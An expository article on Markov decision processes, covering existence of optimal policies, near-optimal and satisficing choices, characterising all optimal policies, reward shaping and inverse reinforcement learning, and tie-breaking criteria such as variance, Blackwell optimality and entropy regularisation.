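The usual conditions for an optimal policy to exist are that the set of policies is compact and the average reward is a continuous function of the policy. A set of policies is compact if every infinite sequence of policies in it has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. Xia and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists under these conditions. Some sequence of policies has average rewards that approach the supremum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a policy in the set, and by continuity that policy's average reward is the supremum.

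In the row of states, the deterministic stationary policies form a compact set, but the average reward is not continuous on it. Two policies are close if they agree in the first k states for some large k, so the policies "advance to state k and stay there" converge to "always advance" as k grows. The average rewards of these policies, 1 − 1/k, approach 1, but always advancing has an average reward of 0. In a variant where staying in state i gives a reward of −1/i and advancing gives 0, the averages do converge to that of always advancing, which is optimal.

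*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) proves that, under weaker conditions, discounted problems have an optimal stationary policy for any given distribution of starting states. Each state must have a compact set of actions, the transition probabilities must vary continuously with the action, and the rewards must be upper semicontinuous, meaning they cannot suddenly drop at a limit. Rewards may be unbounded if, as n grows, the discounted rewards still to come after step n shrink to zero at a rate that holds for all policies. The result also holds when the agent must keep other returns above set minimums, as long as some policy can do so, but the optimal policy may then have to be random.

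The endless routes illustrate the first and third of these conditions. Suppose we add a limiting route that the numbered routes approach. If it pays 1, always taking it is optimal. The same is true if it pays 2, because an upward jump in payoff at the limit doesn't prevent a best policy from existing. But if it pays nothing, there is still no best policy, even though the set of routes is now compact.

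The condition on later rewards excludes the example of Hordijk and Tijms. The condition holds, for instance, if the upper bound on rewards grows by a factor of at most δ per step and γδ is below 1. In their example δ is 1/γ, so γδ is 1. If the payments grow slightly more slowly, an optimal policy exists. With γ = 0.9 and a payment of (1 − 1/i) × 1.1ⁱ in state i, for example, γδ is 0.99. An agent in state 1 should then stop in state 10 or 11, either of which gives a discounted return of about 0.90.

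None of this gives the robot a policy that is best at both depots. Any weighted score does have a maximum, because the robot's probability p lies in the compact interval from 0 to 1 and the values vary continuously with p.

### Near-optimal policies, other criteria and fewer options

Someone who still has to choose a policy can accept one whose expected return is close to the supremum. In the endless-routes example, always taking a route numbered 1,000 or higher comes within 0.01 of it. If the supremum from a given start is finite, then by definition, for every ε above zero there is a policy that comes within ε of it from that start, called an ε-optimal policy. The definition doesn't show how to find such a policy or measure how far it falls short.

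However, a single stationary policy may not be close to the supremum from every starting state. In *Positive Dynamic Programming*, Peerzada (2024) describes an undiscounted example that Blackwell published in 1967. An agent in state n can cash in, collecting 2ⁿ − 1 dollars one at a time, or gamble, which moves it to state n + 1 with probability ½ and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Gambling k times and then cashing in has an expected return of 2ⁿ − 2⁻ᵏ, so the supremum is 2ⁿ.

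A deterministic stationary policy either never cashes in and earns nothing, or cashes in at some state n and falls a dollar short of the supremum when it starts there. An agent that remembers where it started can gamble seven times and then cash in, which leaves it less than a cent short. A random stationary policy that cashes in with probability 0.01 in every state also comes close, falling about two cents short from every start.

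The result also depends on how one measures closeness. A policy of gambling below state 10 and cashing in from state 10 onwards is never more than 0.1% below the supremum, although it falls a dollar short wherever it cashes in. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that such a policy exists for any percentage above zero, as long as there are countably many states, no reward is negative and every supremum is finite.

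Changing the criterion may produce an exact optimum, but which policy is optimal can depend heavily on the new criterion. In the row of states from Puterman's textbook, the best place to settle is state 4 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and state 10 or 11 when it is 0.99. In an example from Naik and colleagues, γ determines whether a reward of 1 now is better than a reward of 2 five steps later. An agent that maximises discounted value therefore solves a different problem when γ changes.

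A third approach is to limit the options. If the courier considers only the first 100 routes, route 100 is optimal and worth 9.9. Engineers do something similar when a machine's actions form a continuous range, such as all throttle settings between 0 and 1. *Quantized Stationary Control Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, Linder and Yüksel, 2013) analyses policies that round each action to the nearest point on a finite grid. It shows that the rounded policy's discounted cost approaches the original's as the grid gets finer, provided the set of actions is compact and the costs and transitions are suitably continuous.

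The length of the list is as arbitrary as the choice of ε. With 1,000 routes instead of 100, the courier could have had 9.99.

### Choosing when there is always something better

Philosophers have also discussed the problem that Hordijk and Tijms's agent faces with its payments. John Pollock introduced "EverBetter Wine" in a 1983 paper, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). The wine keeps improving for ever, whereas an ordinary fine wine eventually goes bad, and Pollock asks when we should drink it. It will always be better tomorrow, but someone who always waits will never drink it.

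According to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, what one should do has no single answer when no option is best. They imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If longer lives are always better but their value has an upper bound, the most useful advice is to pick a large number of years, which gets you close to the bound. If every extra year adds the same amount, there is no bound to get close to, and one can only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two. The endless routes have an upper bound of 10, so the advice for the bounded case applies and route 1,000 is a sensible choice.

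It also matters whether an agent chooses once or repeatedly. In another of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden. She cares more about staying than about the apple. Taking any particular piece is better than leaving it, whatever she does with the others. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and has to leave.

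If Eve makes a single decision about the whole apple, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that the reasoning is invalid. With infinitely many options, she isn't obliged to choose a plan that includes a given piece just because taking that piece is better. She could reasonably take a million pieces and stop.

They reach a different conclusion if Eve decides piece by piece, cannot commit herself in advance, and is sure that her present choice won't affect later ones. Then, they say, she is rationally required to take every piece, even though doing so gets her expelled. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece for her benefit. Each should recommend taking it, and together these recommendations lead to her expulsion. In their view, Eve isn't irrational and suffers only because she cannot bind herself.

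Meacham (2010) disagrees in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that agents' inability to bind themselves does not by itself excuse a decision rule that leads them to disaster, and that accepting this excuse would have surprising consequences in other debates about decision theory.

An agent in an MDP can use a policy as a binding plan if it sticks to it. An agent programmed to stop in state 100 of the Hordijk and Tijms example gets 1.10. If it instead chooses in each state between stopping now and stopping one step later, it always prefers to wait, so it never stops and gets nothing. A finite discounted MDP doesn't have this problem, because an optimal policy is still optimal from every state the agent reaches, so the agent never gains by abandoning it.

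Pollock later took the more radical position, in *Against Optimality*, that the idea of an optimal plan makes no sense outside toy problems. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may have a higher expected value than only delivering to the first. But delivering to the first and then recharging is better still, and one can keep adding useful errands to either plan. Almost every plan therefore has a competitor with a higher expected value.

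That argument applies to plans of limited scope. A policy in an MDP specifies what to do in every state, so there are no further errands to add, and in the finite discounted case there is always an optimal policy. Pollock also considered master plans, which cover everything an agent does. He says that there may be no best master plan, and that real agents could not find one even if it existed (summary of his 2006 book *Thinking about Acting*, on his *Publications* page, 2013). He proposes that they look for a good master plan and improve on it when they find a better one.

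Choosing an option because it is good enough is called satisficing, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational. Critics ask why anyone would knowingly pass up a better option that is no harder to get. If the reason is that better options take effort to find, they say, then satisficing is just optimising with that effort included. For example, if the courier with endless routes had to pay a one-off fee of 0.001n to open route n, the total value would be 10 − 10/n − 0.001n. Route 100 would then be best, at 9.8, so the courier could optimise instead of settling for a route that is good enough.

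Defenders reply that an option's own merits can justify choosing it, without comparing it with the alternatives. Their case is strongest when there is no best option and no such fee. Whichever route the courier chooses, a better one is available at no extra cost, so a rule against passing up better options would forbid every choice. Some choices are still less reasonable than others. Route 2 is worth only 5, so a courier that chose it would give up almost half of what it could easily have had.

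## Finding every optimal policy

A finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 always has an optimal policy, and it may have many. The courier's road and ferry have the same average reward, so taking the ferry and returning is exactly as good as taking the road and returning. One can find all the optimal policies without comparing them one by one.

### From action values to policies

The procedure starts from the optimal values v*, which value iteration provides. They give the optimal action value of every action:

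q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) v*(s′).

The optimal actions in a state are those with the highest q*. A stationary policy is optimal if it chooses only optimal actions in every state, whatever probabilities it assigns to them. Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, describe the same construction, in which breaking ties between optimal actions in every possible way, including at random, produces the set of all optimal policies.

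For the courier, v* is 10 at the depot and 9 at the outpost. The last column gives each action's gap, v*(s) − q*(s, a).

| State | Action | q* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Road | 10 | 0 |
| Depot | Ferry | 10 | 0 |
| Depot | Walk | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Outpost | Return | 9 | 0 |
| Outpost | Stay | 8.6 | 0.4 |

Two of the courier's six deterministic policies are therefore uniformly optimal: road and return, and ferry and return. Mixing road and ferry in any proportion gives infinitely many more. If the robot starts at the depot, its choice at the outpost makes no difference, so four of the six are optimal.

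All optimal policies have the same values, because each is at least as good as every other. They also have the same action values, since q* depends only on v*, the rewards and the transition probabilities. So it doesn't matter which optimal policy one finds first.

To see that the procedure misses nothing, take any policy π and add up the gaps of the actions it takes:

v*(s) − vπ(s) = E[ gap(s₀, a₀) + γ gap(s₁, a₁) + γ² gap(s₂, a₂) + … ],

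where s₀ = s. Each gap is v* of the current state, minus the reward, minus γ times the expected v* of the next state. When we add the discounted gaps, the v* terms cancel in pairs, leaving v*(s) minus the expected return. Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, uses the version of this identity for a fixed number of steps. For a courier that always walks, the gaps add up to 0.1 × 10 = 1, which matches its known shortfall at the depot.

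No gap is negative, so the total is zero only if the policy never takes an action with a positive gap in any state it reaches. A uniformly optimal policy must avoid such actions in every state, since any state can be the start, while a start-state optimal policy must avoid them only in the states it can reach. The identity also holds for policies with memory, so a courier that alternates between road and ferry is optimal too.

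### Which sets of policies can be optimal

Any optimal action at the depot can be combined with any optimal action at the outpost. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this independence is the only restriction on a set of optimal policies. A set of stationary policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it can be built by choosing a non-empty list of allowed actions for each state and including every policy that takes only listed actions.

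One direction follows from the procedure because, for a given reward, each state's list consists of the actions with the highest q* in that state, and all optimal policies share the same q*.

For the other direction, suppose we are given the lists. We set the reward to 0 for every listed action and −1 for every other action. A policy that takes only listed actions has a return of 0, the highest possible. A policy that takes unlisted actions with probability p > 0 in some state has an expected first reward of −p there, and no later reward is positive, so it isn't optimal. This works for any transition probabilities and any discount factor below 1.

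The courier's six deterministic policies form 63 non-empty sets. Only 7 × 3 = 21 of them can be the set of deterministic optimal policies for some reward, because there are 7 possible lists of optimal actions at the depot and 3 at the outpost. For example, (road, return) and (walk, stay) can't be the only two optimal policies, because if both are optimal, so are (road, stay) and (walk, return). A Markov reward therefore can't express a task in which choices in different states have to match, such as "always go in the same direction".

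Any mixture of deterministic optimal policies is also optimal. The 2024 paper *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* describes the set of all optimal policies as the convex hull of the deterministic ones, meaning the set of all their weighted averages.

The theorem is about uniform optimality, and the set of policies that are optimal from a fixed start can have a more complicated shape. Suppose the courier had one more action at the depot, a supply run that earns 1.9 and takes it to the outpost. The supply run is worth 1.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 10, the same as the road. From the depot, "supply run and return" and "road and stay" are both optimal. But "supply run and stay" is worth only 1.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.4, so whether staying lowers the return depends on which action the courier takes at the depot.

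### The geometry of visit frequencies

A second way to see the optimal policies is to describe each policy by how often it takes each action. The discounted visit frequency of a state and action is

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with each time discounted for delay. The expected return is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), a weighted sum of the rewards.

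For a courier that starts at the depot, the frequencies of road, ferry and walking add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The possible frequencies form a triangle with corners (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The return is 10 minus a tenth of the walking frequency, so it is highest along the edge between the road and ferry corners.

In a general MDP, the discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it:

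Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s, a) x(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. These equations are linear and no frequency can be negative, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy's probabilities in every state it visits.

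If the courier is equally likely to start at either place, its polytope has three dimensions and six corners, one for each deterministic policy. The three corners for policies that return from the outpost form a triangle in which the depot frequencies add up to 9.5. The three for policies that stay form a smaller triangle, in which the depot frequencies add up to 5. The optimal policies lie on the edge between "road and return" and "ferry and return".

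According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the polytope is always the convex hull of the points for the deterministic policies. Finding an optimal policy is then a linear programming problem, because it means maximising a linear function over a polytope. The points that reach the maximum always form a face, which may be a single corner, an edge, a larger flat side or the whole polytope.

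Every face contains a corner, which also proves that some deterministic policy is optimal. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) use this argument for average reward in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*. The argument fails when an agent can't tell some states apart, because the frequencies it can achieve then generally don't form a convex set.

Visit frequencies leave out what a policy would do in states it never reaches. Starting from the depot, the policies "road and return" and "road and stay" have the same visit frequencies. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) points out that the optimal visit frequencies of states can be unique even when several actions are optimal in a state that no optimal policy visits.

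The number of corners can be very large. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) constructs a two-step problem with m possible second states and two actions in each. Each state is twice as likely to be reached as the one before, so the 2ᵐ deterministic policies all have different expected totals, just as different strings of m binary digits represent different numbers. With 20 second states, there are over a million policies to compare but only 40 second-step action values.

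### When to expect ties

Two policies with visit frequencies x and x′ have the same return only if Σ (x − x′) r = 0. If the frequencies differ, the rewards that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume in the space of all rewards. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many such hyperplanes. So if the rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that any two deterministic policies with different visit frequencies tie is zero. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves this for rewards that depend only on the state.

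With that kind of reward, the courier's road, ferry and walk would always tie, because all three lead from the depot back to the depot. Breaking the tie would require changing where they lead. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) keeps a non-constant state reward fixed, draws the transition probabilities at random, and shows that exactly one deterministic policy is then optimal, except in a set of environments with zero volume. Each deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is optimal gives n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

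Ties are more common in practice than these results might suggest. Designers usually pick rewards such as 0, 1 and −1 rather than drawing them from a continuous distribution, and they build environments with regular layouts.

Suppose an agent has to cross an open five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner, with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9. There are 70 shortest paths, each eight steps long. Two moves are optimal in 16 of the squares, so the grid has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic optimal policies.

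Sparse rewards, which are zero on most steps, have a similar effect. If a game program receives 1 for a win and nothing else, and rewards are not discounted, a quick forced win is worth the same as a slow one. In a position where the program will lose whatever it does, every move is optimal. Tasks with many right answers also produce ties. If a programming agent receives 1 whenever its code passes all the tests, all passing programs are equally good by that measure, however different they are.

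A tiny random change to the rewards would break most of these ties but would hardly affect the policies' values. If no reward changes by more than δ, no policy's value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). A previously optimal policy then falls short of the new optimum by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 for δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9.

### Telling a tie from a small gap

Someone who knows the courier's table can see that the road and the ferry tie, but a learner has to estimate the ferry's average reward from crossings that pay 2 or 0. After 100 crossings, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.1, as large as the gap between the road and walking. After an odd number of crossings, the average can't equal 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore usually find only one "best" action at the depot, and which one it finds depends on chance.

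More data narrows the range but can't prove that two averages are exactly equal. If the ferry's true average were 0.99, the learner would need about 40,000 crossings before the difference was twice the typical error. If it were exactly 1, a smaller difference would always remain possible.

One remedy is to allow a margin. If every estimated action value is within ε of the truth, an optimal action's estimate is at most 2ε below the highest estimate. A list of all actions within 2ε of the highest estimate therefore includes every optimal action, but it may also include actions up to 4ε worse than optimal. At the courier's depot, where the smallest positive gap is 0.1, the list contains exactly the optimal actions if ε is below 0.025. However, a learner doesn't usually know the smallest gap beforehand.

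When a neural network estimates the values, an update based on one state can change the ranking of actions in others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studies how quickly greedy policies change during learning. Switches between equivalent actions can explain only a minority of the changes in its experiments. Another possible reason is that when two actions have close values, a small error can rank the worse one first. An algorithm that widened the gaps between values reduced the changes. Even an agent that plays the video game Pong nearly perfectly may keep changing its choices in states where the action hardly matters.

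### Different rewards, same optimal policies

Many different reward functions can also have the same optimal policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as does adding the same number to every reward if the process never ends. Hidajat stresses that the size of a change to the rewards is a poor guide to its effect. Raising the courier's rewards for road and ferry from 1 to 100 doesn't change its optimal policies, but raising the reward for walking from 0.9 to 1.01 while the other two stay at 1 makes walking the only optimal choice at the depot.

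A more surprising change, called potential-based shaping, adds a different bonus to each transition. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied it as a way to guide a learner. One gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the discounted bonuses add up to

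[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and −γΦ(s₁) cancel, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term tends to zero as T grows. The total bonus is therefore −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's value in state s falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of policies stays the same, including any ties. If the process can end, every final state must have zero potential, because otherwise the remaining term would depend on where and when the process ended.

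Other bonuses can fail badly. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

The next table shows four rewards with the same optimal policies for the courier. The ferry's figures are averages.

| Reward | Road | Ferry | Walk | Return | Stay |
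|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shaped, Φ = 5 at the depot and 0 at the outpost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Shaped, Φ = v* | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0 for optimal actions, −1 for others | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Under the original reward, the robot has to look ahead to see that returning is better than staying. In the second row, returning has the higher immediate reward. When the potential is v*, the optimal value becomes zero in every state, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* observe, and each reward is minus the action's gap. An agent could then act optimally by looking only at the next reward. But supplying this potential requires having already solved the problem.

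The reward in the last row goes beyond shaping, because it changes the sizes of the gaps. It has the same optimal policies as the other rewards but can rank the non-optimal policies differently. If the agent is equally likely to start at the depot or the outpost, "walk and return" has a higher expected return than "road and stay" under the original reward (8.55 against 7.5). The last reward reverses that order, giving −9.5 for "walk and return" and −5 for "road and stay".

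Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward with a given set of optimal policies. One can generate them all by choosing any number Ψ(s) for each state and any positive gap for each non-optimal action, with a gap of zero for the optimal ones, and setting

r(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) Ψ(s′) − gap(s, a).

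Ψ is then the optimal value. If all gaps are zero, every action is optimal. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that only one reward does this for a given Ψ. Such rewards need not be uniform. For example, giving the courier a reward of 1 for each action at the depot, 0 for returning and 0.9 for staying makes all six deterministic policies optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added bonus that is safe without further assumptions about the MDP. The larger family above is consistent with this result because, unlike shaping, changing a gap safely requires knowing which actions are optimal.

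### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, but even perfect knowledge of an optimal policy does not determine Ψ or the positive gaps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that any stationary policy is optimal under some reward, so saying only that an agent maximises some reward does not rule out any of these policies.

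In practice, an observer often knows less than the whole set of optimal actions. A courier that always takes the road might prefer it to the ferry or might be indifferent between them. Skalse and colleagues therefore assume that the observed policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. States the agent never visits are a further problem. The depot has no route to the outpost, so we learn nothing about the courier's rewards at the outpost by watching it at the depot. If there were a route and the courier never took it, we could at least infer a limit on how attractive the outpost is.

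Mistakes can reveal more about the reward than perfect behaviour does. Suppose the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−β × gap), where β measures how reliably it avoids mistakes. With β = 10, it takes the road and the ferry 42% of the time each and walks the other 16%. An observer who knows β can calculate from these figures that walking has a gap of 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that such behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that leave the average reward for each state and action the same. They caution that people's behaviour is unlikely to fit this model exactly.

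One response to the remaining ambiguity is to keep the whole set of feasible rewards, meaning all those that fit, instead of a single estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach.

Any reward with the right optimal set is enough to reproduce optimal behaviour in the same environment, but it may fail in a different one. Suppose an observer has inferred the third reward in the table, which gives 0 for returning and −0.4 for staying. If the route back to the depot then closes, a robot that tries to return remains at the outpost. Under the original reward, it should now stay, because staying has a value of 5 and trying to return has a value of 0. Under the inferred reward, it should keep trying to return, because that has a value of 0 and staying has a value of −4.

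The inferred reward fails because the old destinations are built into its values. If the observer had kept the shaping bonus as a formula that depends on the next state, the bonus for a failed return would have been 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and staying would have been the better choice. The robot's behaviour before the closure fits both versions equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for rewards that may depend on the next state. If the data constrain the reward for each state and action only through its average, they place no limit on what that average could be once the action's transition probabilities change.

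## Choosing among policies that are equally good

When there are several optimal policies, the agent still has to follow one of them. They all have the same expected return, but they can behave very differently. A courier that always takes the road from the depot gets a return of exactly 10. One that always takes the ferry gets 10 on average, but its return can be anything from 0 to 20.

Often nobody makes this choice on purpose. A program that picks the first action in a list that has the highest value will take the road if the road comes before the other tied actions. Someone who wants to choose deliberately can compare the tied policies by a second criterion, or change the objective so that only one policy is optimal.

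### Risk

On each trip the ferry's reward is either 1 above or 1 below its average, so its variance is 1. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by 0.9ᵗ, and therefore its variance by 0.81ᵗ. Because the trips are independent, the variance of the return is the sum 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The standard deviation is about 2.3, while the road's return doesn't vary.

Good and bad crossings partly cancel out over time. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this does not happen. With γ = ½, one action always leads to a return of 2, while the other leads to a return of 4 or 0 with equal chance, depending on a single random move.

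A cautious designer can choose the optimal policy with the lowest variance. One policy achieves this in every state at once, for much the same reason that an optimal policy exists. All optimal policies have the same average return, so the one with the lowest variance is the one with the lowest expected squared return. Writing M(s) for that quantity, and r and s′ for the next reward and state, we get

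M(s) = E[ r² + 2γ r v*(s′) + γ² M(s′) ].

This is a Bellman equation with discount factor γ², in which the first two terms take the place of the reward and the agent minimises their discounted total. The existence proof therefore applies again when the agent is restricted to optimal actions. At the depot, M is 100 for the road and about 105.3 for the ferry. Subtracting 100, the square of the average return, gives the variances of 0 and about 5.3.

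Choosing this way doesn't reduce expected return, but it only helps when policies tie exactly. If the ferry's average reward were 1.001, it would be the only optimal choice at the depot, however much its rewards varied. Low variance also isn't always desirable. A courier firm that needs a return above 10 to survive should take the ferry, because its return exceeds 10 half the time and the road's never does.

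### Gain and bias

Two policies may tie under one discount factor γ but not under another. If the task does not determine γ, one can first compare policies by their long-run average reward per step, called the gain. Rewards from any finite number of steps do not affect it. A courier that leaves the outpost at once has a gain of 1, and so does one that first stays there for a thousand steps.

The bias measures what the gain leaves out. It is the expected total of the differences between the rewards and the gain g:

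b(s) = E[ (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + … ].

(If the running total keeps oscillating, the bias is its long-run average.) A courier that leaves the outpost at once earns 0 and then 1 on every later step, so its bias there is −1. If it instead tosses a coin on each step to decide whether to stay, it stays once on average, earning 0.5 less than the gain, and loses another 1 on the way back. Its bias is then −1.5. Staying for a thousand steps before leaving gives a bias of −501.

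For discount factors close to 1, a policy's value is approximately g/(1 − γ) + b. With γ = 0.9, the approximation gives 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 for the courier that tosses a coin, and the exact value is about 8.64.

Policies with the same gain and bias can still differ. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward of 1 either now or one step later. Both plans have gain 0 and bias 1, but with any discounting the earlier reward is worth more. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe a series of further criteria for separating tied policies. Each criterion is the bias of a new problem whose reward is the previous bias with its sign reversed, and it compares only the policies that are still tied. The first of these criteria is −1 for collecting the reward now and −2 for waiting, so collecting it now ranks higher.

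### Blackwell optimality

A policy that is optimal by every criterion in this series is Blackwell-optimal. Equivalently, it is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023). For any deterministic policy, solving the Bellman equations gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, these values stop crossing at some point below 1. Beyond that point the ranking of policies in each state never changes, so a policy that is optimal for one γ in that range is optimal for every larger one.

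At the courier's outpost, returning and then taking the road has value γ/(1 − γ), and staying forever has value 0.5/(1 − γ). These are equal only when γ = 0.5. The robot should stay if γ is lower than that and return if it is higher.

Grand-Clément and Petrik call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. For any γ above it, every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. The definition covers every discounted-optimal policy because an algorithm might find any of them. At γ = 0.5, for example, both returning and staying are optimal, but only returning is Blackwell-optimal. Someone who knows the threshold, or any upper bound on it below 1, can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a discounted problem with γ above that value.

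The threshold can be very close to 1. If staying at the outpost earned 0.999 per step instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 0.999. A Blackwell-optimal courier would still leave, giving up 0.999 on the first step to earn an extra 0.001 on each later one, and would take about a thousand steps to make up the loss. This choice makes sense for an agent that will run indefinitely, but not for one that may soon stop.

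An upper bound must therefore account for how small the differences between rewards or probabilities can be. In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) assume that the rewards are integers of absolute value at most W and that the transition probabilities have a common denominator. According to their survey of earlier work, some problems with n states and random transitions have thresholds where 1/(1 − γ) is on the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a thousand for 30 states and a billion for 90. If all transitions are deterministic and only the gain matters, 1/(1 − γ) never needs to exceed 8Wn³.

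They improve on earlier upper bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, rather than all pairs of policies. This leads to simpler polynomials. They also show that checking a number of criteria proportional to √(n(1 + log W)), rather than the whole series, is enough to guarantee Blackwell optimality. For deterministic problems, their upper and lower bounds on the threshold still differ.

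As with the road and the ferry, an agent that has to learn the rewards can never be sure that a tie is exact, and the best choice may depend on whether it is. In an example from Boone and Tuynman, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The first policy earns more at the start, so it alone has the best bias if θ is exactly zero, but the second is better in the long run if θ is even slightly positive.

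Boone and Tuynman's learning algorithm allows a margin for ties and shrinks the margin as it collects more data, so its probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero. They assume that every state can be reached from every other, and prove that a learning algorithm can determine when to stop only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for both gain and bias. Otherwise, the algorithm may find a right policy but can never confirm that it is right.

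Outside finite MDPs, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. In the endless row of states from Puterman's textbook, the best place to settle moves further along as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for all large γ. Even when a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, it may not have the highest gain, whereas in a finite MDP every such policy does. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives a counterexample with bounded rewards, countably many states and finitely many actions.

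*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) studies robust MDPs, in which the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst of them. In one example, the policies' worst-case values oscillate as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. This can happen even if the worst case for each state and action is independent of the others. For any ε > 0, some policy still comes within ε of the best return per step for all γ close enough to 1. An exact Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the set has a sufficiently simple mathematical form, as nearly all sets used in practice do. But if the worst cases for different actions in the same state depend on each other, there may not even be a policy with the highest gain.

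### Entropy regularisation

All these criteria leave the road and the ferry tied, because their average rewards are the same on every step. Entropy regularisation breaks the tie by rewarding the agent for being unpredictable. On each step, the agent receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ p log p, where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often.

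With this bonus, exactly one policy is optimal. It takes each action with probability proportional to e^(q/τ), where q is the action value with future bonuses included. All three actions at the depot lead back to the depot, so their values differ only by their immediate rewards:

| Temperature | Road | Ferry | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
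| 0.02 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00002 |

The last column also gives the expected return lost to regularisation, because a courier that always walks loses 1 in total. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy is worth about 9.845 instead of 10, and the loss soon becomes negligible as the temperature falls. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that this loss shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, at a rate that depends on the problem. Earlier estimates guaranteed only that the loss was at most proportional to τ.

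As the temperature tends to zero, the probabilities at the depot tend to ½, ½ and 0. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP the limit is the optimal policy with the highest total discounted entropy. That policy doesn't always give equal probability to the optimal actions in each state.

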